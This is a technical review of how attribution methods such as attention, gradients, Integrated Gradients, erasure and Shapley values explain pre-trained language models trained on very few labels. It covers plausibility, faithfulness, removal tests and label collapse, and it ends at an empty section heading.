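# Attribution-score explanations of pre-trained language models in low-resource settings

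## Attribution scores, scarce labels and the two tests of an explanation

An attribution method gives each word of a text a number, called an attribution score, for how much that word contributed to a language model's prediction. Suppose a sentiment classifier, which sorts texts into positive and negative, labels the film review "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" positive with a probability of 0.78. An attribution method might then give "gorgeous" 0.40, "seductive" 0.30, "movie" 0.15, "witty" 0.10 and "a" 0.05 (these scores are invented but typical). Most readers will take such scores to mean that the classifier chose positive mainly because of "gorgeous" and "seductive". However, attribution methods disagree. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) illustrates this with the same review, for which one method picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive" and another picks out "a" and "movie".

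Researchers have mostly tested attribution methods on models with plenty of training data. The seven datasets in the *ERASER* benchmark (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) have training sets of 1,600 to about 912,000 examples, but many people who want to classify texts have only a few dozen. In *Explaining Pre-Trained Language Models with Attribution Scores*, Zhou, Adel and colleagues (2024) varied the size of the training set, starting from eight examples, to see whether the scores get better or worse as it grows.

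### Three ways to adapt a pre-trained model

A pre-trained model is a neural network that its developers have trained on a large body of text, without task labels, before a user applies it to a task. For encoder models such as BERT and RoBERTa, the developers hide some of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text and train the network to restore them from the text on both sides. Decoder models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 learn to predict each token from the ones before it (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Transparent AI*).

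Encoders are still heavily used, though they look dated beside current chatbots. Clavié, Cooper and Warner (2025), in *It's All in The [MASK]*, note that they accounted for most model downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. On four benchmarks with fixed labels, *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) found that adapted encoders matched or beat GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since superseded, while costing much less and responding much faster.

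The traditional way to adapt an encoder is to add a new classification layer. The encoder turns the review into vectors (lists of numbers), and the layer converts one of those vectors into a probability for each label. Training on the labeled examples adjusts the weights of both the layer and the encoder, producing a *fine-tuned model*. The layer's weights start at random values. Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020) point out in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* that a two-label task on RoBERTa-large adds 2,048 of these weights, which is a lot to learn from 32 examples.

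A *prompt-based model* needs no new layer. The user wraps the review in a template with a blank, such as "a gorgeous witty seductive movie. It was ___.", and the model does what it did in pre-training, which is to score the words of its vocabulary as fillers. A *verbalizer*, a table that the user fixes beforehand, ties one filler to each label: here "great" to positive and "terrible" to negative. Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, convert the raw scores *s* of the fillers into probabilities like this:

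P(positive) = exp(*s*(great)) / [exp(*s*(great)) + exp(*s*(terrible))]

A score 1.27 higher for "great" than for "terrible" gives the 0.78 in the example. The user can apply the model in this form with no labels, or first update its weights on whatever labeled examples are available.

The choice of fillers affects accuracy, though less than one might expect when the model is fine-tuned. Gao and colleagues trained on 16 examples per label and reached 92.7% accuracy on SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences, using "great" for positive and "terrible" for negative. Using "cat" and "dog" instead gave 91.5%, while swapping "great" and "terrible" reduced accuracy to 83.2%. Evidently 32 examples are enough to teach the model an arbitrary pairing of words and labels, but not enough to fully override the words' ordinary meanings.

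*In-context learning* puts the labeled examples in the prompt. For example, the prompt may contain a few reviews with their labels, followed by a new review, which the model classifies by continuing the text. It does this "with no gradient update at all" (Qu, 2026, *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling*), meaning that no training step changes the pre-trained weights.

Researchers call both the fill-in-the-blank approach and in-context learning "prompting", which causes a lot of confusion. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021), a survey of the field, uses "fixed-prompt LM tuning" for methods that fix the template and change the model's weights, and "tuning-free prompting" for methods that change neither, such as in-context learning. Zhou and colleagues used both approaches. For RoBERTa-large, they used eight labeled examples to update the bias terms, a small subset of the weights.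 For Vicuna, a decoder-based chat model, they put the eight examples into every prompt.

This difference affects what attribution scores can explain. If eight examples have changed the model's weights, scores on the words of a new review cannot show which example was responsible for the prediction. If the examples are in the prompt, they are part of the input, so an attribution method can in principle score their words too.

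### Two meanings of "low-resource"

The term "low-resource" covers two technically quite different situations. In the first, labels are scarce. There may be plenty of English film reviews, for example, but only sixteen with labels. The pre-trained model already handles the language well and lacks only the task. In the second, the language has so little written text that pre-training barely covered it, and labels alone cannot make up for that. The two can occur together, since annotation costs money and there are many languages, but evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, worked entirely in English and simulated a shortage of labels by drawing small samples from large datasets.

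Another problem is that tokenizers tend to break unfamiliar words in a poorly covered language into many pieces, each of which gets only a share of the word's score. Basu and Chakraborty report an 8.1-fold expansion for Hindi in GPT-2, but find that splitting alone does not predict how good the explanations are.

*Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) gives a sense of how many labels count as few. It reports how many labeled examples a small specialized model needs before it outperforms a general large model that has had no task training. The average was about 100, but the number varied widely. To beat large models prompted without any examples, fine-tuning needed 40 labels on a news-topic dataset and 350 on SST-2 when average results were compared. To come out ahead even in an unlucky run, it needed 900 labels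 on SST-2.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that people who ask whether the scores are any good usually treat two questions as one. The first is about *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans. The second is about *faithfulness*, which is how accurately the explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction.

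An explanation can be faithful without being plausible, and the reverse. Suppose someone trains a model on eight reviews, and the four positive ones all happen to contain the word "movie" while the four negative ones all say "film". The model may learn to treat "movie" as a sign of a positive review. It then correctly labels "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" as positive, and a faithful explanation puts nearly the whole score on "movie". This looks absurd to a human reader. An explanation that put the score on "gorgeous" would look far better but would be false. A developer needs the faithful explanation, because it shows that the model will also label "a tedious movie" as positive.

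Jacovi and Goldberg consider the opposite combination, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, which may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a sensible-looking explanation, and assumes the explanation describes how the model works.

Researchers mostly measure plausibility using *human highlights*, the words that annotators marked as the reason for the correct label. This only approximates plausibility as Jacovi and Goldberg define it, because nobody asks the annotators whether the model's explanation convinces them. They mark their own reasons, and a program compares these with the explanation. Their instructions also shape what they mark. In e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, annotators work with labels for whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. DeYoung and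 colleagues report that annotators had to mark at least one word in each sentence for a contradiction, and could mark words only in the second sentence when the first left the matter open. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) reports that they also had to write an explanation using the marked words.

People following such rules agree fairly well on what to highlight. DeYoung and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 for e-SNLI and 0.71 for film reviews, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Even a second person would therefore not reproduce the highlights exactly. Highlights also exist for only a limited range of tasks, as Palikhe and colleagues complain.

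The usual measure of agreement for word scores is *average precision*. It is computed by ranking the words by score, finding the share of highlighted words from the top of the ranking down to each highlighted word, and averaging those shares. For example, annotators might highlight "gorgeous", "witty" and "seductive". The scores at the start of this section rank the words as gorgeous, seductive, movie, witty, a. The highlighted words are at ranks 1, 2 and 4, so the shares are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and the average precision is 0.92. The faithful explanation of the "movie" model scores much lower. If it ranks "movie" first and "a" second, the shares are 1/3, 2/4 and 3/5, and the average precision is 0.48.

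That 0.48 is the lowest value possible here, and a random ordering of the five words scores 0.73 on average, so a result of 0.70 would be worse than random. The random average rises as annotators highlight more words, so an average precision means little without the random average for the same texts. Zhou and colleagues calculated random averages of 0.436 for a collection of tweets and 0.476 for e-SNLI, the two datasets they used.

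Faithfulness is harder to measure, because nobody can observe the process that an explanation should match. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls it an open validation problem for this reason. Most researchers fall back on *removal tests*, which delete or mask words and record what happens to the prediction. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two that have become standard:

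- *Comprehensiveness* is the fall in the probability of the predicted label when the top-scoring words are gone. A large fall is good.
- *Sufficiency* is the fall when only the top-scoring words remain. A small fall is good.

In Basu and Chakraborty's example, the two words "gorgeous seductive" on their own get a probability of 0.72, so sufficiency is 0.78 − 0.72 = 0.06. If the leftover text "a witty movie" got 0.55 (an invented figure), comprehensiveness would be 0.23. To decide how many words count as top-scoring, DeYoung and colleagues either use the average number that humans highlight or repeat the test with the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens and average the results. Both measures require the model to classify mutilated text of a kind that was rare in its training data, and this weakness becomes serious for poor models.

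In real data too, more plausible explanations are not always more faithful. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared attention, a set of weights internal to the model, with LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the predictions on altered copies of the text. Attention agreed better with human highlights (0.42 against 0.28 on a measure close to average precision), while LIME had better comprehensiveness (0.19 against 0.13). Basu and Chakraborty tested three language models on e-SNLI and found essentially no correlation across individual examples between overlap with human highlights and success in their removal test. With about 400 examples per model, they could have missed a weak correlation, but probably not a strong one. Neither study varied the amount of training data, but a shortage of labels seems unlikely to bring plausibility and faithfulness into agreement.

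### Why scarcity might matter

The most basic worry is that a model trained on very few labels may have learned nothing to explain. When Schick and Schütze trained RoBERTa-large with a new classification layer on ten labeled examples, it reached 25.0% accuracy on news articles with four possible topics and 10.1% on questions with ten possible categories, which is no better than guessing. With fifty examples, accuracy on the news articles was 82.1%. An attribution method gives every word a score in either case, and the scores may not show which model they came from.

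Weak models also distort the comparison with human highlights. The highlights give reasons for the correct label, so when the model predicts the wrong one, as a weak model often does, a faithful explanation should disagree with them. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly rule out using correct labels to test faithfulness, because it should be possible to explain wrong predictions as well as correct ones.

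Training on few labels can also be unstable. Gao and colleagues warn that results may change dramatically with a new draw of training examples, so they average over five draws. Pecher and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning experiment 100 times. If training on a different sixteen reviews can produce a noticeably better or worse model, it can presumably also produce one that relies on different words, so a user who trains only once will see only one of the possible explanations.

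With few examples, a model can also pick up accidental cues, like "movie" above. Schick and Schütze illustrate this with two texts that have different labels. One praises the best pizza the writer ever had, and the other says that better sushi is available at half the price. A third text calls the pizza average and not worth the money. It belongs with the first text if the labels are about the type of food, but with the second if they are about whether the writer mentions prices. Two examples are not enough to determine which rule is right, and a model that picks the wrong one can still fit both. A faithful explanation would be most valuable in this situation.

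Explanations are also hardest to check when labels are scarce, because few are left over for checking. Gao and colleagues keep their development set, the labeled examples used to choose training settings, as small as the training set, since a larger one would defeat the point of learning from little data. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) repeats the warning that results look too good when researchers ignore this. The problem is worse for explanations. Zhou and colleagues could measure plausibility for a model trained on eight examples only because their scarcity was artificial, and they had test sets of 1,449 tweets and 9,825 sentence pairs with human highlights. Someone who really has only eight labels has no such test set. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can still be measured, since they use the model's own predicted label and run on unlabeled text,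 so a user with almost no labeled data has to rely on these removal tests more than anyone else.

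## How the scores are computed and what the mathematics guarantees

Computing attribution scores requires only a trained model and a text, not labels. Several of the methods also come with mathematical proofs, though these are limited in scope. The proofs hold regardless of how much data there is, so they should appeal to someone with eight labels and no test set.

### The number that the scores explain

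An attribution method explains a single number, so the user first has to choose where in the model to take it from. In a fine-tuned model, it is usually the probability that the classification layer gives to the predicted label. The layer computes this from the vector at a special token that the tokenizer puts in front of every text. In a prompt-based encoder, the number comes from the model's scores for the fillers "great" and "terrible" in the template's blank.

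A decoder has no blank to fill and can generate any text, so Zhou and colleagues prompted Vicuna to output only the label. If the output was one of the label words, they explained that word, and otherwise they explained the first token of the output. For all three kinds of model, they explained the predicted label, because a real user does not know the correct one. They scored only the words of the text itself, not those of the template.

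When the model fills in a blank, the scores also depend on whether the number being explained is the probability of "great" among all words or only among the two fillers. Suppose a model gives "great" 0.050 and "terrible" 0.014 among all words, which the verbalizer converts to a probability of 0.78 for the positive label. If deleting an input word halves both word probabilities, the probability of "great" falls by 0.025, but the label's probability stays at 0.78. Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, partly address this by explaining the difference between the probabilities of the answer and a rival answer, so a word that raises both by the same amount scores zero.

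In what follows, *F* stands for whichever number the user has chosen.

### Attention weights

All the pre-trained models discussed here are transformers. Each layer of a transformer updates the vector at one position by mixing in information from other positions, and the attention weights are the proportions of the mix. The weight on token *i* is

*a*(*i*) = exp(*q*·*k*(*i*)/√*d*) / Σ exp(*q*·*k*(*u*)/√*d*), summing over all tokens *u*.

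Here *q* is a vector computed from the position that the layer is updating, *k*(*i*) is a vector computed from token *i*, and *d* is the length of both. The weights are positive and add up to 1. Each layer has several "heads", which compute different weights in parallel. To get one score per word, Zhou and colleagues took the last layer's weights at the blank (or at the special first token of a fine-tuned model), averaged them over the heads and rescaled them to cover only the words of the text. This takes a single run of the model, but the user needs access to its internals.

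The attention formula does not include a label, so each word gets the same score whether the user asks about the positive or the negative label. Attention weights are also never negative, so they cannot show that a word counted against the prediction.

A large attention weight also does not guarantee a large effect. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) analyzes a one-layer transformer in which each head's output is a sum over tokens of *a*(*i*) × *w*·*v*(*i*). Here *a*(*i*) is the attention weight on token *i*, *v*(*i*) holds the information taken from that token, and *w* holds the weights of the final layer. If *w*·*v*(*i*) is zero, the token adds nothing to the sum, however much attention it gets. In deeper models, the vector at "movie" already contains information from "gorgeous" by the last layer, so a large weight on "movie" may be due to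 "gorgeous".

### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

A model represents each token at its input by a vector, the token's embedding. The gradient of *F* gives the rate at which *F* changes as each coordinate of the embedding changes. Two simple scores follow from it, where *xᵢⱼ* is coordinate *j* of token *i*:

- Gradient norm: Σⱼ |∂*F*/∂*xᵢⱼ*|
- Input times gradient: Σⱼ *xᵢⱼ* · ∂*F*/∂*xᵢⱼ*

Gradient norm and input times gradient both need the model's weights, one forward pass and one backward pass, which computes the gradients for all tokens at once. Gradient norm measures how sensitive *F* is to small changes in the token and is never negative, whereas input times gradient can be positive or negative.

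Both scores can mislead because they depend on the gradient at the actual text. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example *f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*), which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, so both scores are 0, even though *x* is the only reason the output is 1 rather than 0. Something similar can happen when a classifier is almost certain, because a small change in any word barely changes its probability.

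Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, measures the slope all the way from a baseline input *x*′, an "empty" input, to the real one:

IG for coordinate *i* = (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + *t*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*xᵢ* d*t*

The software picks evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two inputs, computes the gradient at each point, averages the gradients and multiplies the average by the distance between the inputs. In the example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1. For a text, the software then adds up the scores of each token's coordinates.

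Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum of the scores within 5% of its correct value, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model.

### Erasure and Shapley Value Sampling

Token erasure is the simplest method of all:

erasure score of word *i* = *F*(text) − *F*(text without word *i*)

Scoring tokens by erasing them one at a time takes one run of the model for the full text and one more for each token. If the user erases a token by deleting it or replacing it with a placeholder, they need only the model's output probabilities. Ye and colleagues instead blocked attention to the token in every layer, which leaves the positions of the other tokens unchanged but requires access to the model's internals.

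Erasure goes wrong when words depend on each other. Take the two-word review "not good" and suppose that a model gives these probabilities for positive (the figures are invented):

| Words present | Probability of positive |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0.4 |
| "good" | 0.9 |
| "not good" | 0.2 |

The erasure score of "not" is 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7, and that of "good" is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. These scores sum to −0.9, but the two words together changed the probability by only −0.3, from 0.5 to 0.2. The totals differ because adding the erasure scores counts the interaction between the words twice.

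The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players. To compute it for a text, start with no words, add them one at a time in some order, and record how much *F* changes as each word arrives. Then average over all possible orders. There are two orders here:

- If "not" comes first, it changes the probability by 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and "good" then changes it by 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2.
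- If "good" comes first, it changes the probability by 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and "not" then changes it by 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7.

The averages are −0.4 for "not" and 0.1 for "good", and they sum to −0.3 as they should. If the user explains the predicted label, which is negative, both signs flip.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, also give the average as a sum over sets of words:

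Shapley value of *i* = Σ over sets *S* without *i* of |*S*|!(*n* − |*S*| − 1)!/*n*! × [*F*(*S* and *i*) − *F*(*S*)]

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the tokens in *S* come before *i*. A text of *n* tokens has 2ⁿ subsets, which is over a million for 20 tokens, so an exact calculation is usually impractical. Shapley Value Sampling instead averages over a limited number of randomly drawn orders. The estimate is right on average, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders drawn.

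The remaining error can be large compared with the scores. In the example, each random order gives "good" either −0.2 or 0.4 with equal chance, so a single draw has a standard deviation of 0.3. With 25 orders, the standard error is 0.3/√25 = 0.06, while the true score is 0.1. The estimate has the wrong sign about one time in twenty. Halving the error requires four times as many orders. Two words don't require sampling, but longer texts have the same problem wherever a word's effect depends heavily on its neighbors.

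The choice of *F* can matter just as much. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes software that explains the logarithm of the probability of a chosen output. With logarithms of the same four probabilities, the exact Shapley value of "good" changes from 0.1 to −0.05, so the word counts against a positive label instead of for it. A comparison between a decoder and an encoder should therefore use scores computed on the same scale.

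The costs differ widely, as the following table shows for a text of 20 tokens.

| Method | Access needed | Runs of the model | Can be negative | Adds up to the change in *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | internals | 1 | no | no |
| Gradient norm | weights | 1, plus 1 backward | no | no |
| Input times gradient | weights | 1, plus 1 backward | yes | not in general |
| Integrated Gradients | weights | 20–300, each with a backward run | yes | yes |
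| Erasure | output probabilities | 21 | yes | not in general |
| Shapley Value Sampling, 25 orders | output probabilities | about 500 | yes | yes |

### Completeness and the baseline

The last column of the table is *completeness*, the property that the scores add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline. Integrated Gradients has it because, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change. Shapley values have it because, in whatever order the parts of the text are added, the successive changes in output add up to the difference between the full text and the empty one.

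Completeness lets a user read a score as a share of a total and check the arithmetic. If the scores from Integrated Gradients do not add up to the total, the user needs more points along the line between the baseline and the input. This check is useless for Shapley Value Sampling, because the scores from each sampled order of the features add up exactly, even when the individual scores are far off.

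Completeness is one of several desirable properties, or axioms. Under the *dummy* axiom, a word that never affects the output scores zero. Under *linearity*, if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. Under *symmetry*, interchangeable inputs get equal scores. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that, given a value of *F* for every set of words, only one way of dividing the total satisfies all four axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues prove a similar uniqueness result for Integrated Gradients among methods that add up slopes along a single path.

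The axioms single out two methods, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value, so they don't settle which scores are right. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two on the function min(*x*₁, *x*₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives the whole score of 1 to *x*₁, because *x*₁ is the smaller value all along the line from baseline to input. The Shapley value gives each input ½. Both methods are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one is "somewhat subjective".

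Scores also depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey use the function *x*₁*x*₂ at the input (1, 1). With baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each input ½. With baseline (1, 0), it gives 0 to *x*₁ and 1 to *x*₂, since only *x*₂ differs from the baseline. The model and its output are the same in both cases, but each set of scores measures the inputs' contributions relative to a different baseline.

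Text has no obviously correct baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an embedding of all zeros. They admit that this does not correspond to any real text, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors, so a zero vector represents unimportance. This argument seems weak when labels are scarce, because a pre-trained model then gets its word vectors almost entirely from pre-training. When Zhou and colleagues updated only the bias terms of RoBERTa on eight examples, the word vectors did not change. A small vector may then show that a word mattered little for filling in blanks during pre-training, but the word could still matter for sentiment.

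Miglani and colleagues prefer replacements that keep the text natural, such as another city in place of "Palm Coast". The score then measures the effect of "Palm Coast" compared with the other city, which may not be what the user wants to know. Deleting or masking words compares each word with its absence but produces odd texts, and Shapley Value Sampling runs the model on many of them.

Sundararajan and colleagues also advise choosing a baseline for which the output is near zero. A classifier with two labels cannot satisfy this for both, because its probabilities add up to 1. The best compromise is a baseline for which both probabilities are near 0.5, but a poorly trained model's output may be far from that. If the model gives the positive label a probability of about 0.9 for every text, including the baseline, then *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′) is always close to zero, and the scores are either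 tiny or cancel out. Once software has ranked the words or rescaled their scores for display, the result looks like any other explanation. Checking the sum of the scores on a number of texts before looking at individual words can reveal this problem.

### The dispute over attention

Attention weights satisfy none of these axioms in general, but they require no extra computation, and people often present them as explanations. Jain and Wallace challenged this practice in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They mostly tested BiLSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text in both directions, with a single attention layer on top. They reasoned that if attention is faithful, it should agree with other measures of importance, and different attention weights should produce different predictions.

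Attention did not consistently agree with gradients or erasure. On SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged about 0.4, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. The correlation between attention and erasure averaged about 0.33. On newsgroup posts, neither average exceeded 0.14. Gradients and erasure generally agreed with each other much better than attention agreed with either. In a simpler network that does not mix the words before the attention layer, attention's correlation with gradients on SST rose to 0.69, so the weak agreement is probably due to this mixing, which transformers do in every layer.

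Jain and Wallace then kept the rest of the network fixed and shuffled the attention weights, which often made little difference to the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value, and frequently found them. The main exception was the detection of diabetes from hospital notes, where a few words reveal the positive cases.

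Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the network computes its attention weights and its other layers learned to work with them. Changing the weights by hand, separately for each text, does not show that any trained model would produce such weights. It is also unsurprising that many different weightings of a 179-word review, the average length in one dataset, lead to the same yes-or-no answer.

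Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete models to imitate the original predictions while attending to different words. On SST, the imitator had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.823, against 0.831 for the original, with very different attention. But the imitator's attention was less useful when they put each set of weights into a simple network that processes every word in isolation. That network scored 0.824 with the original weights, 0.812 with equal weights, and only 0.592 with weights from an imitator. They concluded that trained attention does capture something meaningful about the words.

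The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing and agree that alternative attention weights should worry anyone looking for the "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model. Their best evidence for attention is that the weights were useful to a different network. This shows that the weights pick out words that are informative for the task, but not that the original model relied on those words. That may be enough for plausibility, but Jain and Wallace have the stronger case on faithfulness.

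As *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out, this debate was mostly about BiLSTMs. Results for transformers look no better. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews experiments in which the heads with the highest average attention weights did not necessarily matter most for performance. None of this work used only a handful of examples (the smallest training set in Jain and Wallace had 1,426 texts), but having less data seems unlikely to help, since a model trained on eight labeled reviews presumably keeps much the same attention patterns it had after pre-training.

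### What a complete score cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the scores from a complete method can fail to show how a model responds to small changes in its input. For a function *f* of one input, with baseline 0 and *x* = 2, a complete method must give the score *f*(2) − *f*(0). This score is 1 for the function from earlier, which is flat at 2. It is also 1 for *x*/2, which is rising at 2, and for a function that rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 2 at *x* = 1 and then falls to 1 at *x* = 2. The score alone therefore does not show whether a small increase in *x* would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

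Their theorem extends this to many inputs and to every method that is both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and Shapley values. Suppose a user uses a feature's score to decide whether the output rises or falls with that feature near the actual input. The user's worst-case chance of being right about a rising model and worst-case chance of being right about a falling one add up to at most 1, a total that tossing a coin also achieves. For any local behavior and any score, the proof constructs a model that has both by bending the function somewhere between the input and the baseline. Neural networks are flexible enough to represent such functions.

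The scores may still be useful in some cases, because the theorem concerns the worst case over all models that a network could represent, and the models that training produces may be better behaved. The theorem also concerns small changes to continuous inputs, which fits Integrated Gradients because it works on embeddings. But people who classify texts mostly want to know what happens if a word is missing or different. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to carry over to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values, but an input that records only whether a word is present has just two.

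A word's positive Shapley value does not imply that the word made the review more positive, though readers can easily infer this. In "not good", the Shapley value of "good" is 0.1, but deleting "good" raises the probability of positive from 0.2 to 0.4.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments with networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets, but none on text. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular family of methods based on Shapley values, performed close to random guessing in almost all of the experiments. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was about as good as guessing on images.

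They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly, as often as necessary. In one example with ten features, they calculate that a reliable answer takes roughly 20,000 runs, but text may require far fewer. To find out whether a classifier relies on "movie", a user could replace it with "film" in a few hundred reviews, which need no labels, and count how many predictions change.

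### One trained function

These guarantees apply to a single trained function, *F*, and none of the axioms involves the training data. They hold equally for a model trained on half a million sentence pairs and for one whose classification layer still has its random starting weights. For a given text and baseline, either model has exactly one set of Shapley values, which sum to the difference between its outputs on the text and on the baseline. Scores that satisfy the axioms are therefore no evidence that the model learned its task from eight examples.

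The axioms also do not guarantee that retraining would give the same scores. The closest is *implementation invariance*, which requires equal scores for any two networks that give the same output for every input. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted this partly because training can produce the same function with different weights. With few labels, however, two training runs may well produce different functions, one relying on "movie" and the other on "gorgeous". The axiom then does not apply, and the two sets of scores can differ even though each is correct for its own model.

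Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider features so closely correlated that equally good models can rank them in opposite orders. They give a computer-checked proof that no method can then rank all the features, reflect each model faithfully and also give the same ranking after retraining. Their theorem is about a feature's overall importance to a model, and they tested it mainly on tabular data, not on the words of a single text. But a tiny training set easily creates the same situation. If "movie" and "gorgeous" both occur in all four positive reviews and in none of the negative ones, only pre-training can give the model a reason to prefer one word over the other, because the labels don't distinguish them.

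## Removal tests on models that barely perform the task

Removal tests are the main check available to a user with only eight labeled reviews, but they are valid only if the model's predictions depend on the words of the text. A model with very little training may not meet that condition, and its test results can then look excellent or terrible depending on how the researcher calculates them.

### The removal curve

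A removal curve extends comprehensiveness to many levels of removal. Zhou and colleagues ranked the tokens of each test text by score and measured the model's performance with the top 0%, 10%, 20%, and so on up to 100% of tokens masked. If the scores are faithful, the first few masks hide the words the model relies on and performance drops quickly, so a smaller area under the curve indicates more faithful scores.

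The raw area also depends on how well the model performs before masking. To compare models, Zhou and colleagues divided the area by "the highest possible performance multiplied by the number of thresholds". The highest possible performance could mean a perfect score or the best score that the particular model reaches, usually on unmasked text. The table uses invented figures to show both versions for a task with three equally common labels, taking the area as the sum of the eleven accuracies.

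| Model and ranking of the words | Accuracy as masking increases | Divided by starting accuracy | Divided by perfect accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working model, good ranking | 0.90, 0.60, 0.45, 0.36, then 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Working model, random ranking | falls in a straight line from 0.90 to 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Model that always gives one label, any ranking | 0.33 throughout | 1.00 | 0.33 |

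For the working model, both versions give the good ranking a better score. The last row shows an extreme case of *label collapse*, in which a model gives almost every input the same label. This model's accuracy is 0.33 whether the text is intact or entirely masked. The area is 1.00 when divided by the model's own starting accuracy, which is the worst value in the table. Dividing by perfect accuracy instead gives 0.33, which is better than the score of a good explanation of a working model.

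Neither number depends on the attribution method. Shapley values, attention weights and a random shuffle of the words all get the same result, so the test cannot compare them. Zhou and colleagues subtracted the score that human highlights get in the same test before plotting their results. For a collapsed model the difference is exactly zero, which makes any attribution method look as faithful as the human highlights.

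Using probabilities in place of accuracy does not solve the problem. If the probability of the predicted label barely changes no matter which words are removed, comprehensiveness and sufficiency are both close to zero, which counts as a bad result for comprehensiveness and a good one for sufficiency. A faithful explanation of such a model would give every word a score near zero. But removal tests use only the ranking of the words by score, which doesn't show whether all the scores are near zero.

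### Limits that differ from model to model

Label collapse is the extreme case of a more general problem. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, studied a removal score that averages the fall in the model's output as words disappear one at a time:

removal score = (1/*N*) × Σ [*F*(text) − *F*(text without the top *i* words)], summing over *i* = 1 to *N*

One comparison used two models that each output a weighted sum of four inputs, all equal to 1. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. In both models, the weights are perfectly faithful attribution scores. Removing the inputs one at a time, from largest weight to smallest, lowers the first model's output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0, an average of 0.75. The second model's average is 0.90 because it depends mostly on one input, so the test gives different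 scores to two perfectly faithful explanations.

Real models differ even more. On short restaurant and business reviews, the highest score that any order of the words could reach was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score by the limits for that model and text:

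normalized score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

Both weighted sums then score a perfect 1. Across five datasets, rescaling sometimes changed the ranking of models drastically (the rank correlation between the old and new rankings was as low as 0.25) but mostly preserved the ranking of attribution methods within a model (0.81 or higher). Edin and colleagues recommend rescaling even for two models that differ only in their random seed. Rescaling is at least as necessary when comparing a model trained on eight examples with one trained on thousands.

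The computation is manageable for small encoders. An approximate search over the order of the words took about a minute for a 100-token text on BERT, though trying every order is possible only for the shortest texts.

For a completely collapsed model, the highest and lowest scores are equal, so the formula divides zero by zero and the failure is obvious. A nearly collapsed model is more misleading because the formula still returns a number. If the best and worst orders differ by only 0.005, rescaling stretches that difference over the whole range from 0 to 1. The limits are therefore worth reporting along with the normalized score.

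### Language models before and after fine-tuning

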